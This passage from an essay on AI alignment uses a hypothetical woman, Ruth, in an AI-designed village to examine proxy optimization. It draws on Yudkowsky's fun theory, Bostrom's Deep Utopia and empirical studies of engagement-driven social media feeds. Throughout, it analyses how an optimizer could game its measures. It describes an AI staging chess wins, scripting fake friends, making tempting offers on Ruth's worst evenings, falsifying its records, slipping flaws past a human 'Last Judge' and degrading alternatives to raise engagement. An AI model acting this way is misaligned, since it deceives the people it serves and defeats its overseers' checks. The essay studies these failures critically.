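Carlsmith raises a further problem in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Yudkowsky and others have argued that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future if it pursued them hard enough. If its values left out only boredom, for instance, the future might be a single excellent experience repeated forever. This is an extremal Goodhart failure. The argument doesn't depend on the values belonging to a machine, so if it is sound, it should also apply to two people whose idealized values differ slightly.

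Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be happy with a future of experience machines, which on Yudkowsky's view would be nearly worthless. Even two people who both want to maximize pleasure might, after long reflection, settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would then see the other's ideal universe as having almost no value. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens such differences in values to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a route for many stops, so a passenger going to one of those stops can take any of them, but the lines end in towns far apart.

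Suppose Ruth and her neighbour in the village agree about almost everything except whether their company must be real. The neighbour, like many of the people Weijers surveyed, would choose simulated versions of his loved ones, and would still do so after ideal reflection, while Ruth wouldn't. If the AI designs the village around the neighbour's values, it might replace the last real people with more agreeable simulations, and Ruth would lose what matters most to her.

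Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than worthless, and that the argument about slightly wrong values may be too simple. He doesn't claim that people are as dangerous to one another as a badly designed AI. He thinks much of the danger comes from letting anyone pursue their values without limit. People with different values already live together, partly because nobody has enough power to impose theirs on everyone else.

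Defenders could also hope that Ruth and her neighbour would agree if both reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also doubts that reflection alone will lead people to agree. He and co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit. Agreement would help only if people converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it. MacAskill adds that readers who reject objective moral truth can replace "the right view" with what they would prefer after ideal reflection. Ruth and her neighbour might then be aiming at different targets from the start.

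MacAskill's argument also suggests that agreement may be worth less than it seems. He thinks a world without today's worst problems, and with plenty of what people now want, might achieve only a small part of what is possible. An AI that acted only where everyone's wishes agreed could easily stop at such a world. Yudkowsky would accept this for a time, because he wants the AI to leave options open where humanity hasn't yet decided. MacAskill likewise recommends working towards a society that keeps many futures possible and makes major decisions thoughtfully, instead of committing to one vision now.

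People who disagree could still bargain, the other route MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, but threats can spoil a bargain. Arbital describes a case it credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to make everyone else's life hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks break down, each person has an equal chance of ruling the world. The other 99 percent can then expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, from refusing a deal. They would do slightly better with a deal that gave them nothing, so the 1 percent could demand everything.

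Yampolskiy's separate universes would avoid many of these conflicts. Yudkowsky rejects individual wishes as a starting point because the programmers would have to permanently decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. He thinks people could start with a collective decision and later choose separate worlds, but not the reverse. Separate worlds also don't settle what people may do to the characters inside them. Yudkowsky admits that his own proposal might fail here, because a selfish majority could vote to let anyone create conscious beings and torture them.

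### Is the estimate just another proxy?

Even if everyone accepted one way of idealizing Ruth, the AI's model of her would still be a proxy, and an AI searching hard for the best world would favour worlds that the model overrates. The AI's data all come from a woman who has never been fully informed about anything, so the model has to predict far outside that data. Considered preferences are easier to check, because a real person can say whether the AI has understood her. Researchers have tried building social media feeds around considered preferences.

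The freedom to choose a method of idealization makes this worse. If a few thousand of those 3,628,800 sequences of facts would leave Ruth content with a simple world that takes few resources to build, an AI under pressure to satisfy her could pick one of them without telling her anything false.

Defenders have an answer to the crudest failures. In Arbital's version, what is right for a person depends on their mind as it is now, so a pill that made them approve of murder wouldn't make murder right. The same reasoning rules out the warm bath and the reworded question, since neither changes what the woman, as she was when she first entered the world, would have wanted with full information. This is an advantage over satisfaction as a target, although it doesn't make the AI's estimate of what she would have wanted any more accurate.

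Yudkowsky also answers that the AI doesn't need to predict everything. It could, for example, predict with 99 percent confidence that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with some proposal. Where its predictions are too uncertain or contradictory, it should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. This depends on the AI estimating its own uncertainty accurately. The same model produces both the prediction and the margin of error, so a model that is badly wrong about Ruth may also give a small margin of error for its predictions about her.

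People could inspect the result before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He would allow the programmers about three attempts, because choosing among many versions until one looks acceptable is itself a search. According to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Armstrong described the same danger in his siren worlds, though three attempts give a hidden flaw far fewer chances to get through than an unlimited search would.

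For Ruth's operators, the most defensible use of idealized preferences is therefore as a veto. The AI would propose changes for other reasons, and the operators would block any change that nearly every plausible version of an informed Ruth would reject. Suppose this check misses 5 percent of harmful changes and the AI happens to propose 20 of them in a year. About one will get through, but all 20 might if the AI has learned to look for changes that pass the check.

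## The case for building in goods that satisfaction does not measure

A veto can stop the AI from cutting Ruth off from her brother, but it never adds anything to her life, and it relies on a model of what Ruth would reject if she were informed. The operators could instead choose some goods and have the AI build them into her world, regardless of their effect on her satisfaction score. Objective-list theorists would do this on principle, and other designers might do it because the score doesn't measure some things that most people care about.

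Yudkowsky developed a version of this view, which he called fun theory, in a series of posts from 2008 and 2009. Fun theory is about what a future would need for people to enjoy living in it. *Fun Theory*, a wiki page on the series, calls it a common mistake to maximize only one of the things people value.

### A real chance of losing

*High Challenge* (2008) argues that if people play video games to collect gold and points, an easier game gives them more per hour, and the easiest game is a screen that says "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that designers should remove drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than try to abolish effort. In *Fun Theory in EverQuest*, players similarly complain that World of Warcraft removed the challenge along with the work.

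For some goals, only the result matters. Yudkowsky says that someone who has happily spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should still buy one from an alien for thirty dollars. His claim is about activities that people value partly for their own sake, such as a race, where he thinks it matters that the other runners are real, the runner uses her own strength, and no outside process has already picked the winner.

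A satisfaction maximizer has no reason to respect that last condition. Ruth's chess opponent already blunders once a game. If she gets bored with this, the AI can have her lose twice in a row and then narrowly win on Friday. She would feel that she had earned the win and give the day a 9, although the AI had chosen every result and her moves had made no difference.

### The best day so far

Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) uses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, to warn about a life without novelty. Peer has altered his mind so that he finds carving table legs completely satisfying, and he has finished 162,329 of them. He would score very high on satisfaction, but Yudkowsky is horrified because the latest leg teaches Peer nothing that the earlier ones didn't. Learning uses up novelty, since nobody can have the same insight twice, but it also lets people solve harder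 problems, so Yudkowsky expects that people who keep learning won't run out of novelty.

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) explains that an AI that values only the score would explore for a while and then stop. Suppose it has found a day that Ruth rates at 9, and that trying something new lowers that evening's rating by 2 points on average. She has 10,000 evenings left. A discovery that added 0.1 to each of them would add 1,000 points in total, so an experiment is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1 in 500. Once the easy discoveries are gone and the chance falls below that, the AI gives her the same day for the rest of her life.

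Ruth would probably get bored, and the AI would have to respond when her score fell. But it could raise it again by dulling her boredom or changing the curtains. Yudkowsky points out that slightly changing the colour of a game level's pixels doesn't make the level new.

One commenter asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year. Another mentioned people who still enjoy Mario Kart after playing it thousands of times. These are good reasons not to make novelty compulsory, but Ruth could still lose something if the AI made novelty unavailable.

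### Help that leaves room for effort

Yudkowsky's example in *Free to Optimize* (2009) involves two AIs that give a woman money. The first ensures that she ends up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. If it had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million, so her effort makes no difference to the total. The second AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, and she earns $999,750 on top. It gives 4,000 times as much, but on the view Yudkowsky favours it interferes less, because every dollar she earns adds to her total.

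He also worries that an AI's help could be so dependable that people stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. He rejects the solution of having the AI pretend to be less reliable than it is, because people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

His tentative solution is a world with better rules that stay the same and that people can understand. Gravity stays the same whatever people want, so they can learn how it works and design aeroplanes around it. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, adds that the rules should be the same for everyone, and that the benefits should come from choosing them well at the start, with no optimization pressure on individual lives. Ruth's AI does the opposite when it adjusts her world every night. She can learn to bake if her bread rises because yeast behaves predictably, but not if the AI makes it rise to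 keep her in a good mood.

A commenter doubted that the rules people want would be simple enough. A rule that nobody gets badly hurt is much harder to state than a rule for how yeast behaves at a given temperature, and applying it might take a mind like the one Yudkowsky wants to keep out of people's lives.

### Offers that need refusing every day

*Devil's Offers* (2008) criticizes the future in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, where helpful superintelligent machines offer customers dangerous temptations, such as edits to their own minds. People can refuse, but they have to do so every time. Suppose Ruth can enter permanent bliss whenever she likes, and on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she gives in. Over fifty years, the chance that she gives in at least once is about 84 percent. A satisfaction maximizer would have a strong reason to make this offer, and to make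 it on her worst evenings, because a single yes would secure a satisfaction rating of 10 every night afterwards.

Yudkowsky would make options harder to reach the more dangerous they are. Someone who wanted to stimulate their own pleasure centres would have to learn the neuroscience and build the tools, and by then they would ideally be wise enough not to do it. He suggests that an AI might be justified in banning textbooks in certain fields. Commenters objected that being able to recreate a power is weak evidence that someone is wise enough to use it, and that without textbooks people can't learn from one another's mistakes.

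Some commenters preferred a compulsory delay, or a contract, taken from Wright's novel, that lets a person appoint a guardian to restrain them by force. Both would protect Ruth from a moment of weakness without requiring anyone to decide what she may know, so they look like better designs. But the delay has to come before the change. Yudkowsky warns against trying out a change to one's own mind on the assumption that it can always be reversed, because the changed person may not want to reverse it.

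### What is left when AI does everything better

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, asks what people would live for if everything went right. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a "solved world" where no practical task requires human effort. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he lays out the remaining sources of value one at a time.

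Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he thinks might be the most important good of all. He then adds "experience texture", the content that comes with the pleasure, such as understanding a truth or contemplating something beautiful. People could also have artificial purposes, as golfers do when they accept a rule against carrying the ball to the hole. Other people could also give them more natural purposes. If Ruth's brother wants a letter that she wrote herself, no AI can supply it, and a tradition may not survive if robots perform its rituals. Finally, he suspects that there are "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, that today's emergencies keep us from noticing.

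| Source of value | An example for Ruth | What her satisfaction score would register |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | A warm bath | Nearly all of it |
| Experience texture | Understanding how a Bach suite fits together | Her enjoyment, whether she understands the piece or only feels that she does |
| Artificial purpose | Winning at chess within the rules | Her sense of achievement, even if her opponent lost on purpose |
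| Purposes from other people | Writing a letter that her brother wants from her | Her feeling of being needed, even if the letter never arrives |
| Quiet values | Keeping a promise to her late grandmother | Very little, unless it is on her mind at eleven o'clock |

Asking Ruth to rate how meaningful her day was wouldn't close these gaps. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander notes that people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives, and that advanced enough technology could produce that feeling on demand. The AI could then raise a meaning score as directly as it raises a pleasure score.

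Alexander also finds some of the arranged purposes gimmicky, such as one person pledging to be miserable unless a second person climbs Everest, which would give the second a real reason to climb. He is more impressed by Bostrom's brief references to zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse can die. Anyone designing such a zone would have to decide in advance whether to rescue a dying climber who changes her mind and calls for help.

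A more basic gap concerns how much these goods are worth. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that on one leading theory a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody could do if AI did everything better. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible, but points out that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh great pleasure against a loss of meaning. A designer has to weigh them, because if Ruth spends an hour practising scales, she can't spend it on something more pleasant, such as a bath.

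### Whose list?

The list of goods may reflect its writer's values more than Ruth's. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in another *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, thinks Bostrom is asking about people much like Bostrom himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a writer called Alicorn says that living by one's own strength doesn't appeal to her much. She doesn't mind others wanting it but objects to anyone enforcing it.

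Even sympathetic writers disagree about companionship, the good that matters most in Ruth's case. Yudkowsky advises against offering people artificially perfect partners, because dealing with other minds is one of the richest things people do. Bostrom understands the distaste for AI companions but wonders whether it is a prejudice that a generation raised with them wouldn't share.

The best reply, which answers most of Alicorn's objection, is that a list can guarantee opportunities without making anyone take them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of human capabilities works this way. Ruth wouldn't have to write to her brother, but any letter she did write would reach him.

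Offering people options doesn't fully answer the objection, because one person's option can spoil another person's good. Yudkowsky thinks an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to use it. If he is right, preserving the challenge of chess means that nobody can have a button that wins the game, including people who want one. Golf suggests that the problem is often manageable, since any golfer could pick up the ball and drop it in the hole, yet most still enjoy the game.

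### When the list becomes a score

Suppose the operators accept a list of goods and tell the AI to maximize them. They measure challenge by the number of close games Ruth plays, and friendship by how often somebody confides in her. The AI can then stage the close games and script characters with touching secrets. Adding these measures leaves the AI with the same incentive to cheat as before.

Yudkowsky's conditions offer some protection because many of them concern how something came about. A win has to depend on Ruth's moves, and a friend has to have a mind of their own. The operators could check whether the AI told an opponent to lose, or wrote the secret that a neighbour confided. These questions have definite answers in the AI's records, unlike the question of whether Ruth is living well. The checks only work if the AI can't falsify those records.

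### Floors and totals

A designer could also be required to provide a minimum amount, or floor, of each item on the list, with no instruction to provide more. An invented example shows how this differs from maximizing the list. Ruth has 60 free hours in a week, which she can spend on cards, the cello, her friends, or joking with people around her. The true value of each activity is the square root of the hours she spends on it, so the first hours count most. Her satisfaction score reflects only the cards. The operators' list includes cards, the cello and friends but omits joking, much as Yudkowsky admits that he never got round to writing about humour.

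| Instruction to the AI | Cards | Cello | Friends | Joking | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize satisfaction | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Maximize the total value of the listed goods | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Secure 10 hours each for cello and friends, then maximize satisfaction | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Secure the same 10 hours each, then leave the rest to Ruth | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15.3 |

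The best possible week, with 15 hours for everything, is worth 15.5. Maximizing the list does slightly better than combining floors with a satisfaction maximizer, as long as the AI measures the listed goods correctly. Joking disappears in both cases, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict. The floors do best when the AI stops optimizing once it has met them, but only because this Ruth uses her 40 hours well. If she spent them all on cards, her week would again be worth 12.6.

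Bad measurement hurts both approaches. If scripted friends count as friends but are worth nothing, and the AI uses them throughout, the maximized list falls to 8.9 and the floors with a satisfaction maximizer fall to 9.5. A floor gives the AI no reason to supply more scripted friends than the minimum requires, but the AI can still use them to meet that minimum.

Under a strict floor, no amount of satisfaction can make up for falling below the minimum. That is hard to defend for someone in constant pain who would gladly give up the cello for relief. The operators also have to justify setting the minimum at 10 hours rather than 5, so they still face a smaller version of Hammerton's question about weighing goods.

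How the AI provides the floor also matters. It could watch Ruth's friendships and send new people whenever she dropped below 10 hours. Like the AI that handed over $250, it would then make her own efforts irrelevant up to the minimum, because it would restore her measured hours even if she neglected her friends. Or it could provide fixed conditions, as the second AI did with its flat million. It could ensure that her letters always arrive and that nobody loses to her on purpose, and leave her evenings alone. Whether she has friends would then depend largely on her, and a shy or depressed Ruth might end up with none.

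Yudkowsky's remark about cancer suggests when to use each method. Nobody needs to earn freedom from agony or hunger, so an AI can relieve them whenever they occur. But a friendship or a win at chess is worth less to Ruth if the AI would have given it to her anyway.

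## Does optimizing for engagement give people what they endorse?

Nobody lives in a world like Ruth's yet, but billions of people spend part of each day in a social media feed, the largest existing example of an environment that machines shape around a behavioural proxy. Software chooses what appears in the feed, mostly by predicting what each person will watch, like or reply to. Engineers test changes to the software and tend to keep those that raise use. Researchers have begun to ask users whether they approve of the results.

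### From clicks to surveys

Platforms have replaced their own proxies several times. YouTube once favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and pictures. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, writes in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that when YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 percent. But people also spend hours on videos they later regret watching, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if they gave the video four or five. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube uses a model to predict how they would have answered.

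According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a 2021 report in The Washington Post, Facebook began in 2017 to give emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Its researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or abuse. In 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

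*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer surveys and use those predictions in ranking, and that doing so can make users more likely to stay. But engagement still dominates ranking because users produce far more clicks than survey answers. And if a company keeps a survey signal only when it improves retention, the company is still maximizing retention and is using the survey to do it better.

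### Two selves with one feed

Advertising gives platforms an obvious reason to hold people's attention. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that feeds would serve people badly even without advertising. In their model, the platform wants only to make its users better off, but it sees only what they do. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

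The model divides each user into two selves. The deliberate self decides whether to open the feed and knows roughly what a visit will be worth. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item before the deliberate self can intervene. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to leave.

Suppose Ruth's brother opens a feed of short videos. Each video is worth 2 to him while he still wants to watch, and nothing afterwards. Each takes time that would be worth 1 if he spent it on something else. After each video there is an 80 percent chance that he wants more, so on average he wants five. Those five videos leave him better off by 5 × (2 − 1) = 5.

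He may not stop there, though. Call p the chance that a video pulls him into the next one. Once he has had enough, he watches another p ÷ (1 − p) videos on average, and each costs him 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this pull "moreishness". In general, with v for the value of a video, W for the value of the time it takes and q for the chance of wanting more, the two results are:

- videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)
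- value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The platform can adjust p by choosing different videos. In one version of the example, more moreish videos are no better or worse than the others. In a second, they are more enjoyable, so v rises from 2 towards 2.8 as p rises from 0 towards 1.

| Chance that a video pulls him into the next (p) | Videos watched | Value to him if moreish videos are no better | Value to him if moreish videos are also better |
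|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |

In the first version, every increase in viewing makes him worse off. The platform's engagement numbers would keep improving until p passed 5/6. Then his deliberate self would expect a visit to do more harm than good, and he would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the longest sessions always leaves such a user with a value of exactly zero. In the second version, value rises with viewing at first and then falls. He quits only when p reaches about 0.9, by which time he is watching nearly 14 videos a night.

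Longer sessions can also mean that the feed has improved. If p is 0 and the chance that he wants more rises from 80 to 90 percent, he again watches ten videos, but now he enjoys all of them and the evening is worth 10. The platform can't tell this feed from the worthless one from session length. It would need other evidence, such as a survey or a model of which kinds of video people regret.

The conclusion depends on treating the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues do this openly, but Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies, since a want doesn't gain authority just because more thought went into it. The model's total also leaves out whatever pleasure the impulsive self gets from the extra videos, which a hedonist would count. If that pleasure is large, the brother's long evenings may be better for him than he thinks.

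### What Twitter's algorithm added

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them and hid the page so they couldn't read it yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants the same questions about every tweet, including what its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

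The comparison with followed accounts matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows a dozen angry commentators may want an angry feed, but that choice doesn't explain any extra anger the algorithm adds beyond what the chronological feed contains.

The algorithm increased anger considerably. The table gives its effects in standard deviations, which measure how much chronological tweets ordinarily vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

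| What the participants judged | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

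Milli and colleagues expected readers to feel happier and less angry because they assumed that people return to a product that cheers them up. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, which suggests that a feed can keep people coming back by intensifying both good and bad emotions.

The last two rows bear most directly on endorsement. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but for political tweets they preferred what they would have seen without it. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Time spent was therefore at best a fair guide to what people wanted from tweets in general, and it was misleading for political tweets.

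The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and they judged tweets one at a time in a survey, unlike people normally reading a feed. The study also covers only one point in time. If users had already learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm promotes them, the chronological feed was angrier too, and the comparison understates the algorithm's effect.

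### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to construct an alternative feed. They scored each of the twenty or so tweets a participant had judged as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", then kept the top ten. No one used this feed in daily life.

The new ranking contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's algorithm, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. The feed people had asked for might therefore confirm what they already believed.

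This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. About half were there because the algorithm had predicted engagement, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from political opponents. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between tweets with the same score in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side than the other feeds did.

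Still, the result is a problem for the view that asking people is enough. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own group by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preferences showed them fewer. One explanation is that many people favour their own race or religion on impulse and would rather not, but favour their own party deliberately. If so, more time to reflect won't make them ask to hear from the other party. Whether they *should* hear from it depends on what is good for them or for everyone else, and we can't learn that from a survey of their preferences.

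### Values that the feed promotes

In a more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values rather than single tweets. They studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human judgments then identified the values that posts expressed.

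Epstein and colleagues looked at posts from accounts each person followed and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm fills. They compared the resulting order of values with the person's own ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly, −1 that they were reversed, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Compared with the person's own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
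|---|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promotes | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the person likes | not given | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the person reposts | not given | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the person replies to | not given | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. X's algorithm then selected from those accounts slightly against their values. In a second study, the correlation between the algorithm's selections and users' values was −0.20 for Democrats and just above zero for Republicans. X most strongly promoted the values of obeying rules, the security of society and tradition, and it demoted caring, dependability and concern for nature.

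Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Likes and reposts fit people's values, but people also reply to argue. Suppose a woman who cares about nature sees a post that mocks conservationists and writes an indignant reply. If the algorithm counts her reply as interest, it shows her more such posts, and she replies to those too. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement in the study, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if every other action counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because the most popular posts on X lean towards Republican values, which gives Democrats more to argue with.

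That explanation is plausible but unproven. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, so the reply figures are based on only about 65 replies. The main analysis didn't measure whether those replies were angry. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article about the study, overstates the finding by reporting that users engage more with posts they disagree with, since likes and reposts show the opposite. X's engineers could also produce a similar pattern by favouring conservative posts for everyone, and researchers can't easily rule that out without access to the company's systems.

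A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence than a direct complaint, because someone can care deeply about kindness and still want their feed to warn them about crime. This may be why participants in the earlier audit slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, while the later audit finds that the algorithm works against people's values. Participants in the later audit thought the algorithm was roughly neutral or somewhat favourable to their values, but the mismatch was considerably larger than they believed. This matters for reflective endorsement because people who are content with their feed may not know how poorly it matches their values.

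### Limits people set for themselves

If the two selves of Kleinberg's model are real, people should be willing to restrain themselves in advance. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022) with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants received an app that let them set daily limits on their future use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet their use fell by 16 percent over twelve weeks. The researchers paid another group to cut down for about three weeks. That group still used the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that much of the earlier use was habit.

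Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that poor self-control causes 31 percent of social media use. At that rate, Ruth's brother would watch about 7.2 videos when he wanted five, and the value of his evening would fall from 5 to about 2.8. The estimate depends on their economic model, and people presumably don't mind the other two-thirds of their use. But nearly a third is a lot for a platform to mistake for demand, especially since this part grows when engineers search for anything that lengthens a session.

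### When everyone else is there

Someone can calmly choose to stay on a platform and also wish that it didn't exist, which self-control can't explain. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper. They asked American college students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks. If other students stayed, the average answer was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If everyone left together, the students would instead pay to make it happen, on average $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

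Both answers make sense, because a student who leaves alone misses jokes and invitations, but not if everyone else leaves too. A platform or an economist who looked only at individual choices would conclude that TikTok was worth $59 a month to each student, even though its existence made the average student $28 worse off. Better self-control would not correct this error, because the students are not choosing badly.

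Families who drift into separate universes would be in the same trap, and so might Ruth's village. If her neighbours all spend their evenings at the card tables, the village hall is the only place to find company, and she will keep going there even if they would all prefer their old evenings. American college students are an unusually close-knit group, though, and older people with looser ties may lose less by leaving a platform on their own.

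### People keep coming back

The case for engagement is that people show what they want through what they freely choose to tap on. Twitter users, for example, could switch to the chronological feed whenever they liked, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) pointed out in an early version of their audit. Studies of YouTube found that many viewers of extreme videos, which critics had once blamed on its recommendations, arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites, which suggests that they were looking for them. Economists have also usually trusted choices over survey answers, partly because people may claim to want serious journalism since it sounds better than celebrity gossip.

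People also put a high price on these services. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues, found that the typical American Facebook user wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks. The researchers then paid a random group to leave. Those people ended the month slightly happier than the ones who stayed, though they knew less about the news, and they kept using Facebook less afterwards. Facebook was worth less to them than they had thought before they tried living without it, although the gain in happiness was small, around 0.09 standard deviations.

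Kleinberg's model shows why return visits are weaker evidence of a feed's quality than they seem. Ruth's brother watches eight videos a night and gets a value of 2 from a feed that could have given him 5. He will open it again tomorrow because 2 is better than nothing. His return shows that the feed is better than whatever else he would do that evening, but not that it is nearly as good as it could be. If his friends are all on it, the alternative is poor partly because of the feed.

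Defenders are right, however, that someone has to say what would be better. A chronological feed is a convenient baseline for research, but participants in the Twitter audit liked it slightly less overall than the engagement-based feed. The obvious candidate is a feed based on what people want on reflection. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an early test of this idea, in which people enjoyed the recommendations less but thought their time was better spent.

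### Courts and regulators in 2026

In 2026 courts and regulators began to treat engagement-driven design as a possible harm in itself, mainly to children. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and it set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. A judge later refused to overturn that $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed. On 10 July the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's use of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations broke EU law, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive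 design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). The Commission wants Meta to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). On 6 August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people, and Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, reported that Meta would appeal. His ruling, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), cites an internal Meta slide on which arrows lead from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. It also cites a company estimate that 18.3 percent of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to Ortutay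 and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. These cases mainly concern harm to minors and what Meta told the public, so they provide little evidence about whether most adults would endorse their feeds.

### From a feed to a whole world

In Kleinberg's model, the damage is limited because a feed fills only part of the day and the person can put down the phone. Ruth's brother quits after p passes 5/6 because the rest of his evening is worth something. A world-designing AI controls the rest of the evening too. Suppose it makes his alternatives half as good, so that the time a video takes is worth only 0.5 to him. His five good videos now leave him ahead by 7.5, and each unwanted one sets him back only 0.5, so he will put up with 15 of them before he quits, watching 20 videos in all instead of 10. An AI that maximizes engagement would therefore gain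 as much from making the alternatives worse as from improving the feed, and anyone watching the figures would think he liked the feed more than before.

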